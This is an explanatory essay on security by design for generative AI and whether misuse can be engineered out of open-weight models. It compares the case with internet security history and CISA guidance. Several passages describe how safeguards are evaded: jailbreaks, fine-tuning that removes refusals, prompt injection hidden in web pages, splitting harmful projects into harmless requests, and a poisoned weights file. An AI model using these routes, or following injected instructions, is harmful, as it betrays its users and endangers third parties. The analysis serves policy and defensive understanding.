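# Security by design for generative AI, and whether misuse can be engineered out of openly released models

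## What do security by design, misuse and open weights mean?

Security by design is the practice of building protection into a system from the start instead of adding it after attacks. Engineers developed the idea for operating systems and business software, and many of them now want the makers of generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code on request) to follow it. The AI industry makes this harder by letting anyone, including people who mean harm, download and change several of the most capable models for free. Misuse occurs when someone uses a working system for a harmful purpose. It differs from a security flaw, which is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its design forbids.

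### How a model comes to answer and to refuse

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The program turns the tokens into lists of numbers and combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The code for this arithmetic is fairly short and differs little from one model to the next. A model's skill at French or chemistry is stored in its weights. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion of them, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

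The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and checks, at each position, the probability p it gave to the token that came next. The usual measure of error is −ln p, which is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The training program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the error, moves all of them a tiny step in that direction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar and then facts, because the next word in a chemistry textbook depends on chemistry. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers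 find it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards.

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples, in this case mostly requests paired with good replies. Fine-tuning updates the weights by the same rule as pretraining, but the examples mostly teach the model how to behave and add comparatively few new facts. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These later stages can change a model a good deal. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by putting its existing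 Kimi K3 through much more of this later training, across hundreds of kinds of task.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, belongs to the same family. The developer collects requests that the model should turn down and pairs each with a polite refusal. The training set also needs harmless requests that look alarming, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, paired with proper answers, or the model will start refusing those too. After enough examples, the model gives high probability to the opening words of a refusal when a request resembles the harmful ones, and to the opening words of an answer otherwise. The refusal is a tendency spread across the same weights that encode the model's grammar and chemistry, not a list of forbidden subjects in the program. The training does not erase what the model learned in pretraining, so a model that declines to explain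 something may still contain the explanation.

### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Two main safeguards are built into the weights. One is refusal training. The other is removing material on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model has little to reveal whether or not it refuses. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights.

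Commercial services also have safeguards outside the model. The user logs in, so the company knows which account is making a request and perhaps, if it checks identities, which person. An input filter, usually a smaller model that only sorts requests, checks the text and can block it before it reaches the main model. An output filter then checks the main model's reply and can hold it back. The company also keeps records, so it can notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single message, such as forty innocent-looking questions that add up to one dangerous project, and ban the account.

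The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, divides safeguards more finely. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* separates measures built into the model from "scaffolding" released alongside it, such as filters, and from procedures, such as checking who the customers are. The distinction between the first group and the other two matters most for what survives publication. Measures built into the model are released with the weights. A filter may be released too, but it is a separate program that the new owner can choose not to run, and banning an account doesn't stop someone who can run the model without one.

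### Hosted models, open weights and the steps between

A hosted model is available only through a service that its provider controls. Users send text and get text back, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. People usually download them from a hosting platform, a website that stores models. The largest is Hugging Face.

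Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone has a machine that can run it. TrustList's directory entry *Ergo* lists that model's file sizes as ranging from 626 gigabytes in the most compressed version to 2.22 terabytes in the fullest, or about two bytes for each of its 1.1 trillion weights. That is far more than a home computer holds in memory. A company can rent suitable machines, and a person who has none can pay an inference provider, a firm that runs models for customers. Smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

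Open weights are also not the same thing as open source. In software, an open-source licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the source code for any purpose. The closest counterpart in AI would be the training program together with the training data, or at least a thorough description of the data, which somebody would need to rebuild the model or find out why it behaves as it does. Most developers of open-weight models publish much less, and they may also restrict what people do with the files. The French company Mistral adapted the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, for its Large 4 model; Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, sums up the result as free until you sell model hosting. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. Such a licence gives the developer grounds to sue a business, but it does not technically prevent a stranger who has the files from ignoring its terms.

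Between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one that its makers share completely, there are several stopping points.

| Degree of access | What people outside the company can do |
|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing; only staff run the model |
| Restricted preview | Chosen testers send requests to the developer's servers |
| Public hosted service | Anyone with an account sends requests |
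| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train a private version, which stays on the provider's servers |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | Anyone downloads, runs and changes the model; the licence rules out some uses |
| Fully open | Anyone gets the weights, the training code and the data, under a permissive licence |

Developers often move a model along this scale in stages. Starting with a hosted version lets them watch how people use the model while they can still withhold the weights. Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, a model with one trillion weights, on 6 October 2026. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before releasing the weights. Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, which raised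 its scores for coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and published the weights on 29 October. Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly three trillion weights. The hosted version appeared on 23 October, and the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

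When Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, customers could immediately either use the model on Amazon's cloud service or download it and run it themselves (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). "Hosted" and "open-weight" can therefore describe two ways of getting access to the same model. Amazon can filter and keep records only when the model runs on Amazon's servers.

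These three are among the leading open-weight models of late 2026. The comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo lists them as open models along with GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, and lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as closed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quotes a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Kimi K3.1 Pro, at launch, was second only to Opus 5.5.

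### Security by design, from 1975 to CISA

The classic statement of security by design dates from a time when many people shared one large computer and each needed protection from the others. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published in 1975 by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles. They wrote that the principles could only make flaws fewer and less serious, since "no one knows how to build a system without flaws". Three of the eight matter most here.

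*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. A new account on a company's file server, for example, can't open any folders until an administrator allows it to. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user complains within the day. If the system instead allows everything except what is on a list of prohibitions, nobody complains when the designer forgets one, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

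*Least privilege* means that every program and user gets only the permissions the job requires. For example, a program that prints photographs can read the photo folder but not the email. When something goes wrong, those permissions limit the damage.

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the protective part of a system small and simple. A website might send every login through one short piece of code instead of using a separate check for each page. Ordinary use does not reveal errors in protection, because ordinary users do not try to get in where they should not. Somebody has to look for those errors by reading the code line by line, which people can only do when the code is short.

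Language models fit some of these principles better than others. Least privilege carries over well to the software around a model. For example, an assistant that summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to send them. Refusal training is the reverse of a fail-safe default, because the model answers unless a request resembles something it learned to decline. An oversight in the training examples therefore leaves a gap that is easy to miss, which is the kind of failure that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. Economy of mechanism doesn't carry over to the model itself, because nobody can inspect a trillion numbers line by line.

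Much of the phrase's recent popularity comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which started a Secure by Design programme in April 2023. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, written with the FBI, the National Security Agency and partners abroad, defines the term as building products so that they reasonably protect against malicious actors gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. CISA complained that software makers shipped flawed products and left customers to install the repairs at their own expense. It asked manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security, to be open about weaknesses, and to make top executives responsible for security. CISA states that these three principles apply to all AI systems, though some practices may need changing. It also asked for products that are secure "out of the box", with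 no extra charge for the important protections.

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is voluntary and has no legal force. More than 250 companies signed it, promising progress on matters such as default passwords and security patches, though only after industry executives had pushed back against firmer commitments, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two officials who ran the Secure by Design programme, left the government in 2025. They have since founded their own group to continue the work, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

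CISA still argues for eliminating whole classes of vulnerability, and its own figures show that software makers have responded slowly. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, describes a review from August 2026 in which 41.5 per cent of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Engineers know how to prevent most of these, and CISA attributes their survival to company culture rather than technical difficulty. That is a fair reading for software, because a manufacturer that changes its tools can remove a whole type of flaw from everything it builds afterwards.

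All of this advice assumes that the attacker is an outsider who doesn't control the protections. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around the information, with a door and a guard who does not work for the visitor. In CISA's advice, the manufacturer protects the customer from intruders. The 1975 paper also mentions a more ambitious aim, "putting strings on information", which means keeping some control over what people do with information after they have legitimately received it. For example, a tax adviser sees a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that systems that managed this were rare and the mechanisms incomplete. A developer that publishes a model's weights and still hopes to prevent misuse needs this kind of control over a copy on a stranger's machine, where the stranger decides which programs run. Which protections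 can still work when the user controls the model?

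## Was the internet built without abuse in mind, and is AI repeating the mistake?

People who want security by design for AI often cite the internet as a warning. Much of the usual story is true, but the parts that are wrong change the lesson. In that story, engineers built a network for colleagues who trusted one another, then the public joined, and the missing protection has caused problems ever since. The lesson usually drawn is that protection is much easier to add at the start than later. If so, it should apply especially to a model that its developer can't repair after release.

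The internet grew out of the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department's research agency opened in 1969 to link computers at universities and military contractors. In 1973 Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn began designing TCP/IP, the rules that let separate networks exchange data. The ARPANET switched to them on 1 January 1983.

### What the designers put first

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, was the internet's chief protocol architect in the 1980s. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, gave the main aim as connecting networks that already existed so that people could share them effectively. He then listed seven further goals in order of importance:

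1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail. (A gateway, now usually called a router, passes data from one network to the next.)
2. The internet supports several types of communication service.
3. It works with many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Connecting another computer takes little effort.
7. Operators can account for the resources that people use.

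Clark warned readers that the order of this list mattered, because a different order would have produced "an entirely different network architecture". The designers had military use in mind, so they put survival first and accounting last, since an army at war cares less about who used what. The word "security" isn't on the list. When Clark reissued the paper in 2013 with his own comments, he found the omission somewhat odd and noticed that his discussion of failures did not even hint that somebody might cause them on purpose. His list of requirements for a future internet, from around 2008, starts with security.

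The ranking also determined who would have to provide protection. The designers stored nothing essential about a conversation in the gateways, so that the conversation could continue if a gateway failed. The computers at the two ends keep track of which pieces of data have arrived and which need resending. A gateway only has to read the address on each piece and pass it on, so it has little basis for distinguishing an ordinary message from an attack.

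Clark pointed out in 1988 that this arrangement places more trust in the computers at the ends of the network. Cerf likewise said in eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* (2014) that computers "had to defend themselves" and turn away anyone they could not validate. The plan therefore relied on the people who wrote operating systems and applications, many of whom put features first. Clark told SC Magazine (2019) that the designers had no control over applications and underestimated how much security would depend on them.

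### What they knew about abuse

The designers' recollections conflict. Cerf has written that he and Kahn did not envision people deliberately using the network for theft and fraud. Paul Vixie, who worked on the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, says in Axios' *We built the internet to be insecure* (2018) that it occurred to nobody that people would lie in the "from" field of an email. But Dan Lynch, who ran the computing facilities at the research institute SRI International in the late 1970s, told SC Magazine that when a colonel was keen on email for the military, he changed the colonel's mind by showing him how easy it was to forge. A 1982 specification for gateways warned that a gateway could announce a false route and cause other people's traffic to be lost, and advised programmers to "bear this in mind". So at least some engineers knew about the weaknesses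 but did not treat them as urgent.

"It wasn't that we ignored security, we thought about it a lot," Clark told the magazine. The designers were mostly concerned with keeping secrets between two parties who trust each other. That was the business of the National Security Agency, and almost all the security experts available to advise them came from there. Clark has recalled that the designers knew about untrustworthy people and expected to exclude them, which they could do for a while. Steve Crocker, another member of the ARPANET team, says so few people were involved that it wasn't hard to track down anyone who misbehaved. Clark now believes that the concern with secrecy distracted them from a more common situation, in which strangers want to deal with each other but aren't sure they can trust each other.

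In November 1988, three months after Clark's paper appeared, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It got in through known flaws in the mail software and other programs, and through weak passwords. It could infect the same machine many times, and each copy slowed the machine further until it was useless. Morris said he had meant to draw attention to security flaws. A court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

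The worm is evidence against the policy of exclusion, because Morris was the sort of person the network was meant for. It is weaker evidence against the network's design. TCP/IP delivered the worm's data as it delivered all other data, and would have done the same with encryption. The worm exploited flaws in programs on individual machines, where the designers had placed the responsibility for defence.

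Encryption is still the protection people most often wish the designers had included, and the military did build it. The historian Bradley Fidler explains in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that the Defense Department began designing an encrypted network in 1973 and had it working by 1976, but at the wrong time to influence the civilian internet. According to Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, Cerf worked with the National Security Agency on a secure internet from 1975, but the equipment was classified.

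Researchers described an unclassified alternative, public-key encryption, in 1976, and a practical method, RSA, followed in 1977. Each person has two matching keys and publishes one. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the secret key unlocks it. Clark says such technology had not been invented yet, which is true of 1973 but not of 1983, when the internet launched.

In South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, Cerf gives a better explanation for the later date. He had been working on the protocols for five years and wanted to see whether they worked, and adding encryption would have slowed him down. He also doubts that the students who were most of the early users would have looked after their keys, and thinks encryption might have made the network too difficult to catch on. Steve Crocker agrees that the team traded security for speed.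 Both men are judging their own decisions, but their reasons show that early protection would also have had drawbacks.

### Two repairs and their costs

On the early web, passwords and pages travelled as readable text through every machine on the route. In 1993 a group at the University of Texas led by Simon Lam built a prototype of a "secure sockets" layer. It sat between a program and the network, so programmers could encrypt the program's traffic with only small changes to their code. The browser company Netscape developed its own version a little later, and a descendant of it now protects every address that begins with "https".

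When someone opens a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate. The certificate states that a particular public key belongs to that web address, and it is signed by a company called a certificate authority. The browser checks the signature against its list of trusted authorities. The browser and the site then agree on a new secret key and encrypt everything that follows.

Web pages could be encrypted without rebuilding the internet, which supports Cerf's comment that security is "retrofittable". But adoption was slow. For years, site owners had to buy a certificate and install it by hand, and many never did. Encrypted pages reached about half of page loads only around the start of 2017, after free, automatic certificates became available.

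The system also gave great power to companies that most users never think about. Clark observes in *A social embedding of network security* that browser makers have ultimate control over trust on the web, because their software determines which certificates to accept. One careless certificate authority can also endanger everybody. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch firm DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google's sites. Encryption also protects messages sent to the wrong person, since a criminal who registers an address that resembles a bank's can get a valid certificate for it. Cerf put the number of new phishing sites, which imitate real ones to collect passwords, at 1.4 million a month.

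Email needed a different repair. The original mail protocol lets the sending computer write any return address, much as anyone can on a paper envelope. From the mid-2000s engineers added three checks:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @, publish a list of computers allowed to send its mail.
- **DKIM** has the sending computer attach a signature, which the recipient's mail service checks against a published key.
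- **DMARC** lets the domain's owner tell mail services what to do when neither check confirms the address that the reader sees.

A criminal who sends a message in a bank's name is using a computer that isn't on the bank's list and can't produce the bank's signature, so the recipient's mail service can discard the message if the bank has asked for this.

The checks can also block legitimate mail. A mailing list forwards its members' messages from its own computer, which may not be on the sender's list of approved computers, and it often adds a line at the bottom, which can invalidate the signature. In April 2014 Yahoo told mail services to reject any message from a Yahoo address that failed the checks. Messages that Yahoo users had posted to mailing lists bounced, and list operators had to change their software. Google and Yahoo did not require bulk senders to set up the checks until February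 2024.

The checks also rely on the internet's naming system to look up the lists and keys. Its inventor, Paul Mockapetris, says in Cloudflare's *If I Knew Then What I Know Now* (2017) that its original design had no security either. And the checks don't stop spammers who own a domain and sign everything correctly.

These repairs spread because communication takes two parties. A browser can warn people away from an unencrypted page and a mail service can refuse an unsigned message, so anyone who wants to reach the public eventually has to upgrade. Routing between networks has been harder to fix. Engineers proposed that each network sign its announcements and that a central authority vouch for the signatures, but several countries, including Russia, would not accept a common authority with the United States. The transition was also a problem, because until nearly every network signs, an unsigned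 announcement may come from a criminal or from a company that hasn't started signing.

### The AI comparison, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from the internet to AI runs like this:

1. The internet's designers did not plan for abuse.
2. Adding protection later cost much more than building it in would have.
3. Generative AI resembles the early internet in the ways that matter.
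4. AI developers are also leaving protection for later.
5. Therefore, they should build it in from the start.

The history supports a narrower version of premise 1. The internet's designers planned for equipment failures and thought about spies, but gave little attention to fraud and vandalism by authorized users.

Premise 2 is the hardest to establish, because nobody knows what the alternative would have cost. David Crocker, who helped develop modern email, doubts that there was one. CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity* quotes him calling it "silly" to think engineers could have solved these problems 30 or 40 years ago when they don't know how to solve them today. He overstates the case for eavesdropping, which engineers largely solved on the web with mathematics from the 1970s, but he is much more convincing on spam and fraud, which have survived every fix so far. The historian Janet Abbate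 offers a reason on the same page, saying that people rob banks because the money is there, whatever the quality of the locks. "They thought they were building a classroom, and it turned into a bank," she said of the designers. Starting earlier might have prevented a good deal of forged mail, but there is little reason to think it would have prevented fraud.

Much of premise 3 is right. Clark's network was designed with almost no assumptions about the data it would carry, so it could later carry video calls that nobody had planned for. A language model is similarly general, and the same skill lets it draft both real and fake reminders about unpaid bills. The makers of either technology can't list every abuse in advance because they can't list every use.

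AI has spread even faster than the internet did. The general public came online in the early 1990s, more than two decades after the first ARPANET link, while ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. Cerf told eWeek that the public brought enough "bad guys" to cause a lot of trouble. Chatbots have attracted them too, and someone who wants a scam letter can get one without breaking into anything. Cerf told AARP that the internet is like the roads, where drunk drivers kill people and society works on safety without getting rid of cars.

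The comparison fails at premise 4. The ARPANET's engineers thought they were building a prototype. Alex McKenzie, who worked for the contractor that built it, told Xconomy that nobody there in 1969 expected it to become a worldwide commercial network. AI developers knew the public would use their models, and they worried about misuse before they had much to sell. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for months because of concerns about misuse. Refusal training and Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro are also attempts to deal with misuse before release. These measures may well be inadequate, but if so, the problem is that they work badly or that companies spend too little on them, and advice to think about abuse earlier does little to fix either.

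Safeguards are also harder to repair once a model's weights are published. The provider of a hosted model can change its safeguards overnight, as a browser maker can. A developer that has published weights can't recall the copies, and people who have them can keep using them without anyone's cooperation. Google can reject mail from a computer that skips the sender checks, but it can't block a model running on somebody's laptop.

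The internet's history makes late protection look easier than it will be for open-weight models. Cerf and his colleagues, and later their successors, were able to add protection after the internet was in use, though they did so slowly. The developer of an open-weight model can add it only until the model is published. That deadline is a stronger reason to start early than anything in the internet's history, but only if some protection survives when a user tries to remove it.

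### Can anyone know enough at the start?

Some security professionals think security "from the start" is the wrong ambition. In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, published in April on the website of the security company Root Evidence, Grossman (2026) argues that designers can't defend against attacks that nobody has invented. He lists many techniques that people discovered only after the technology they exploit was in wide use. One is SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Another is the buffer overflow, where a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites something important. Experts still find flaws in encryption methods years after approving them. Grossman doesn't blame this on carelessness, because the research did not exist when the designers did their work.

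He expects the same with AI. Developers will guess at the dangers, get many of them wrong, and learn what matters from real attacks. Since budgets are limited, he would spend less on theoretical risks and more on the places where an AI system can take actions, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems. Companies should restrict those places tightly and watch them closely. His firm promotes a product called Evidence Scan, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the point about unknown attacks doesn't depend on the product.

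The failure to plan for abuse when the internet was built explains less of today's insecurity than Grossman suggests. He writes that if security by design were enough, the industry would have solved cybersecurity already, but he assumes the industry has tried it. The Morris worm used a buffer overflow in 1988, and programmers were still writing new ones decades later, long after the danger was known. CISA's August 2026 review showed that such flaws persist.

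If, as Grossman argues, developers learn what to protect against mainly after release, they need to be able to change the product after release. They can change a hosted model but not weights they have already published, so what they learn goes only into the next model. Grossman does not discuss this consequence for AI, but anyone persuaded by his argument has a reason to want a period of hosted use before publication, as Mistral arranged for Large 4, and probably one longer than three weeks.

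### Making protection worth a company's while

When manufacturers leave out protections they know how to build, the reason is usually money or habit, and governments can influence both. After the US government said in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy that it would embrace security by design, the legal publication Lawfare started a research project on how the law should require it and when companies should be liable for insecure software. In a paper for the project, Lostri and Sherman also asked whether the principle means something different for small companies than for large ones.

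Lawfare's *Security by Design* page summarises the answers, which are mostly practical. Experts largely agree on what security by design means, but less on "security by default", the idea that products should arrive with their protections switched on. Small businesses gain more from guidance toward safer settings than from efforts to eliminate every flaw. Public policy can speed up the adoption of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, such as buffer overflows. The US government already asks its software suppliers to formally attest that they followed secure practices, and Lawfare's contributors want to make that requirement work better. They are less enthusiastic about a government financial backstop for cyber losses, which would first need agreement on security standards and data sharing.

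*"Privacy by Design" Lessons for "Security by Design"* (Sherman, 2024) recommends learning from privacy law, where regulators have spent decades trying to turn a similar slogan into specific duties. *Security by Design in Perspective* (Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, 2025) reviews two years of Lawfare's project on the subject and concludes that security by design has no "static, single end state" (quoted in Beard, 2025, *Lawfare project poses research questions to guide future secure by design work*). It also calls for more research on incentives and on the government's power as a buyer, so the project's central question is still partly open. Google helps to fund Lawfare, and one of Google's heads of policy co-wrote *Security by Design in Perspective*, which is relevant because the subject is how much liability to place on software companies.

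These tools suit a manufacturer that keeps maintaining the product it sells. A government department can demand an attestation from its supplier, but someone who downloads free weights has no purchase contract in which to demand anything. Liability can make a developer more careful before it publishes, but it can't make the developer repair copies that are out of its reach. Liability for insecure software also gets much of its force from angry customers, such as a company that has reason to sue the manufacturer because a flaw leaked its data. A fraudster whose chatbot writes persuasive letters has no such reason to sue, and the victims never dealt with the developer.

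## Why is misuse different from a security flaw?

A customer harmed by a security flaw wants the manufacturer to fix the product, but a fraudster whose chatbot helps with scams wants it to stay as it is. This difference affects what engineers can fix and who will cooperate with the fix.

Suppose a hospital's programmer downloads an open-weight model to summarise patients' notes. Some file formats for weights can hold program instructions as well as numbers, and a criminal has hidden instructions in this file that send the hospital's passwords to the criminal as soon as someone opens it. The model may still summarise notes well, so the programmer has no reason to suspect anything.

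Engineers know how to prevent this by using a file format that stores only numbers, so the file contains no instructions for the program that opens it to run. Hosting platforms and programmers can switch to such a format, and honest users lose nothing they care about.

Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a polite email telling a company's accounts department that a supplier has changed banks, and the model writes a good one. Honest bookkeepers need the same email when a supplier really does change banks. It becomes part of a crime when the fraudster sends it in a real supplier's name with the wrong account number. The model has done what its makers built it to do, so there is no defect to repair. The developer could make the model worse at writing business emails, but that would make it less useful to the bookkeepers too. And if the model is open-weight, the fraudster can keep using the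 old version.

### What CISA asks of AI developers

CISA's advice on AI mostly deals with problems like the hospital's. Two of its officials, Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, start from the premise that AI is a type of software and needs the protections that other software needs. Their requests include the following:

- Programs that open model files should guard against hidden code.
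- Developers should write those programs in memory-safe languages, such as Rust.
- AI engineers should give vulnerabilities identifiers like those of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. A CVE identifier is a public reference number that lets everyone confirm they are discussing the same flaw.
- Models, the software they depend on and their data should appear in a software bill of materials. This is a list of a product's components, which customers can check when someone discovers a flaw in one of them.

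All four measures would help the hospital without hindering the fraudster. The fraudster's copy of the model contains no hidden code, and it can write an email without any memory error. There is no vulnerability to assign a number to, and a complete list of the model's components would reveal no defect. Lai and Spring knew their advice had this limit, since they left the ways adversaries may "use (or misuse)" AI to a future post.

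They also advise engineers to fix ordinary flaws before exotic ones. For example, researchers have shown that specially altered images can make a self-driving car misread the road, but an attacker who can break into the car's computer doesn't need them. This is good advice about attacks on AI systems, but the fraudster isn't attacking one.

A later CISA post by Cable and Black, *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*, does address misuse. Cable and Black sort harms by whether the deployer (whoever runs the model) wants them. A power plant operator does not want a vulnerability in its model, whereas someone who uses a model to make sexual images of people without their consent intends that harm. Cable and Black think developers can more readily protect against harms that the deployer also wants to avoid, and they expect malicious deployers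 to bypass many of the protections against other harms.

CISA has continued to treat the two problems separately. In questions for its advisory committee, CISA (2024) listed secure design for openly licensed AI and protection against misuse of open-weight models as different topics. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* describes CISA's July 2026 guide for federal agencies, which is mostly about whether an agency can trust the software it installs. CISA warns that an AI model can have an open-source licence while its training data stays secret, which may leave an agency unable to tell whether someone has manipulated the model. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), CISA recommends treating such a model as proprietary software of uncertain origin, with stricter precautions.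 This protects the agency from a bad model but doesn't stop people from using models to harm the public.

Under CISA's principles, manufacturers protect their customers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, wanted them to also protect the people those customers might attack. Its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) called CISA's principles a workable foundation for traditional software but said that some concerns unique to AI fall outside them or "necessitate reinterpretation". One of the institute's own principles is to prevent people from using advanced AI to launch cyberattacks. To do this, it recommended identity checks on customers, legal liability for developers whose systems facilitate an attack, and independent audits before release to examine whether people could readily use or modify a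 system to threaten cybersecurity.

The institute also proposed computer chips that run only programs with a mathematical proof that they meet a written specification. This could work well for the hospital, because mathematicians can precisely define "opening this file runs no hidden code." Fraud is much harder to specify. The honest bookkeeper's email and the fraudster's can be identical word for word, so no proof about the text could distinguish them.

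### Jailbreaks belong partly to both

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its refusal training should have made it decline. It exploits a defect in a safeguard, as an intruder exploits a security flaw. But the person exploiting the defect is the model's own user, and any victim is usually someone else.

The standard definition of a vulnerability mostly excludes misuse. The CVE programme requires a negative impact on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, meaning that a secret leaks, someone tampers with the system, or it stops working for the people who need it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a broader category, covering any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. A jailbreak would qualify, but the fraudster's email wouldn't, because writing business emails is well within the scope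 of a general chatbot.

Companies draw the boundary in similar places. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE identifiers and asks people to report them through other channels. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate programme that pays researchers for finding abuse and safety problems even when these don't count as security vulnerabilities. That programme also excludes jailbreaks, although the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological ones. It does pay for reports of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Prompt injection is much closer to the hospital's problem, because the user is the victim. Google also excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme but, unlike OpenAI, excludes prompt injection too, according to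 SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

In its classification of attacks on generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds a category called "misuse enablement" to the traditional three. It defines this as getting round restrictions on a model's outputs, which covers both jailbreaks and fine-tuning that undoes the restrictions. The definition doesn't cover someone who asks for an ordinary email, because no restriction applies to that request.

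Even when misuse depends on a jailbreak, the usual fixes work poorly. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, explain that software engineers can normally replace one component and predict what will change. A language model's knowledge and abilities are entangled in its weights, so a developer who corrects one behaviour may well disturb others. Filters for forbidden phrases also do badly, because people can word the same request in many ways. Zhu and colleagues compare attacks on these models to the tricks con artists play on an organisation's staff, which software patches have never stopped.

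### Harm that the model cannot see

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on circumstances outside the model. Someone who wants to misuse the model can leave those circumstances out of the prompt. The model then lacks the information it would need to refuse correctly, however well its developers have trained it.

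The main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could make the model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Cheating on homework presents the same difficulty, because the model isn't told that a teacher set the question.

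A person can also divide a harmful project into harmless parts. Narayanan and Kapoor point to research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading stories on social media had about 50 times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could therefore use even a model that never wrote a false sentence, by asking it for accurate summaries of real news and adding the misleading framing afterwards.

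Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They wrote that much of the information was already public and that the hard part was the practical work, such as growing cells in a laboratory. Most questions about that work are ones any biologist might ask, so a model that could never help a terrorist would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. They were writing about the models of early 2024. The fact that the information is public is less reassuring when a model can coach someone through the practical steps, but it is still difficult to tell a biologist from a terrorist.

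McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers judge a system in the setting where people use it. A self-driving car, for example, is safe or unsafe on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Researchers studying the most advanced AI models more often consider the model apart from any particular use. Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach can't settle most questions about misuse, and they would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

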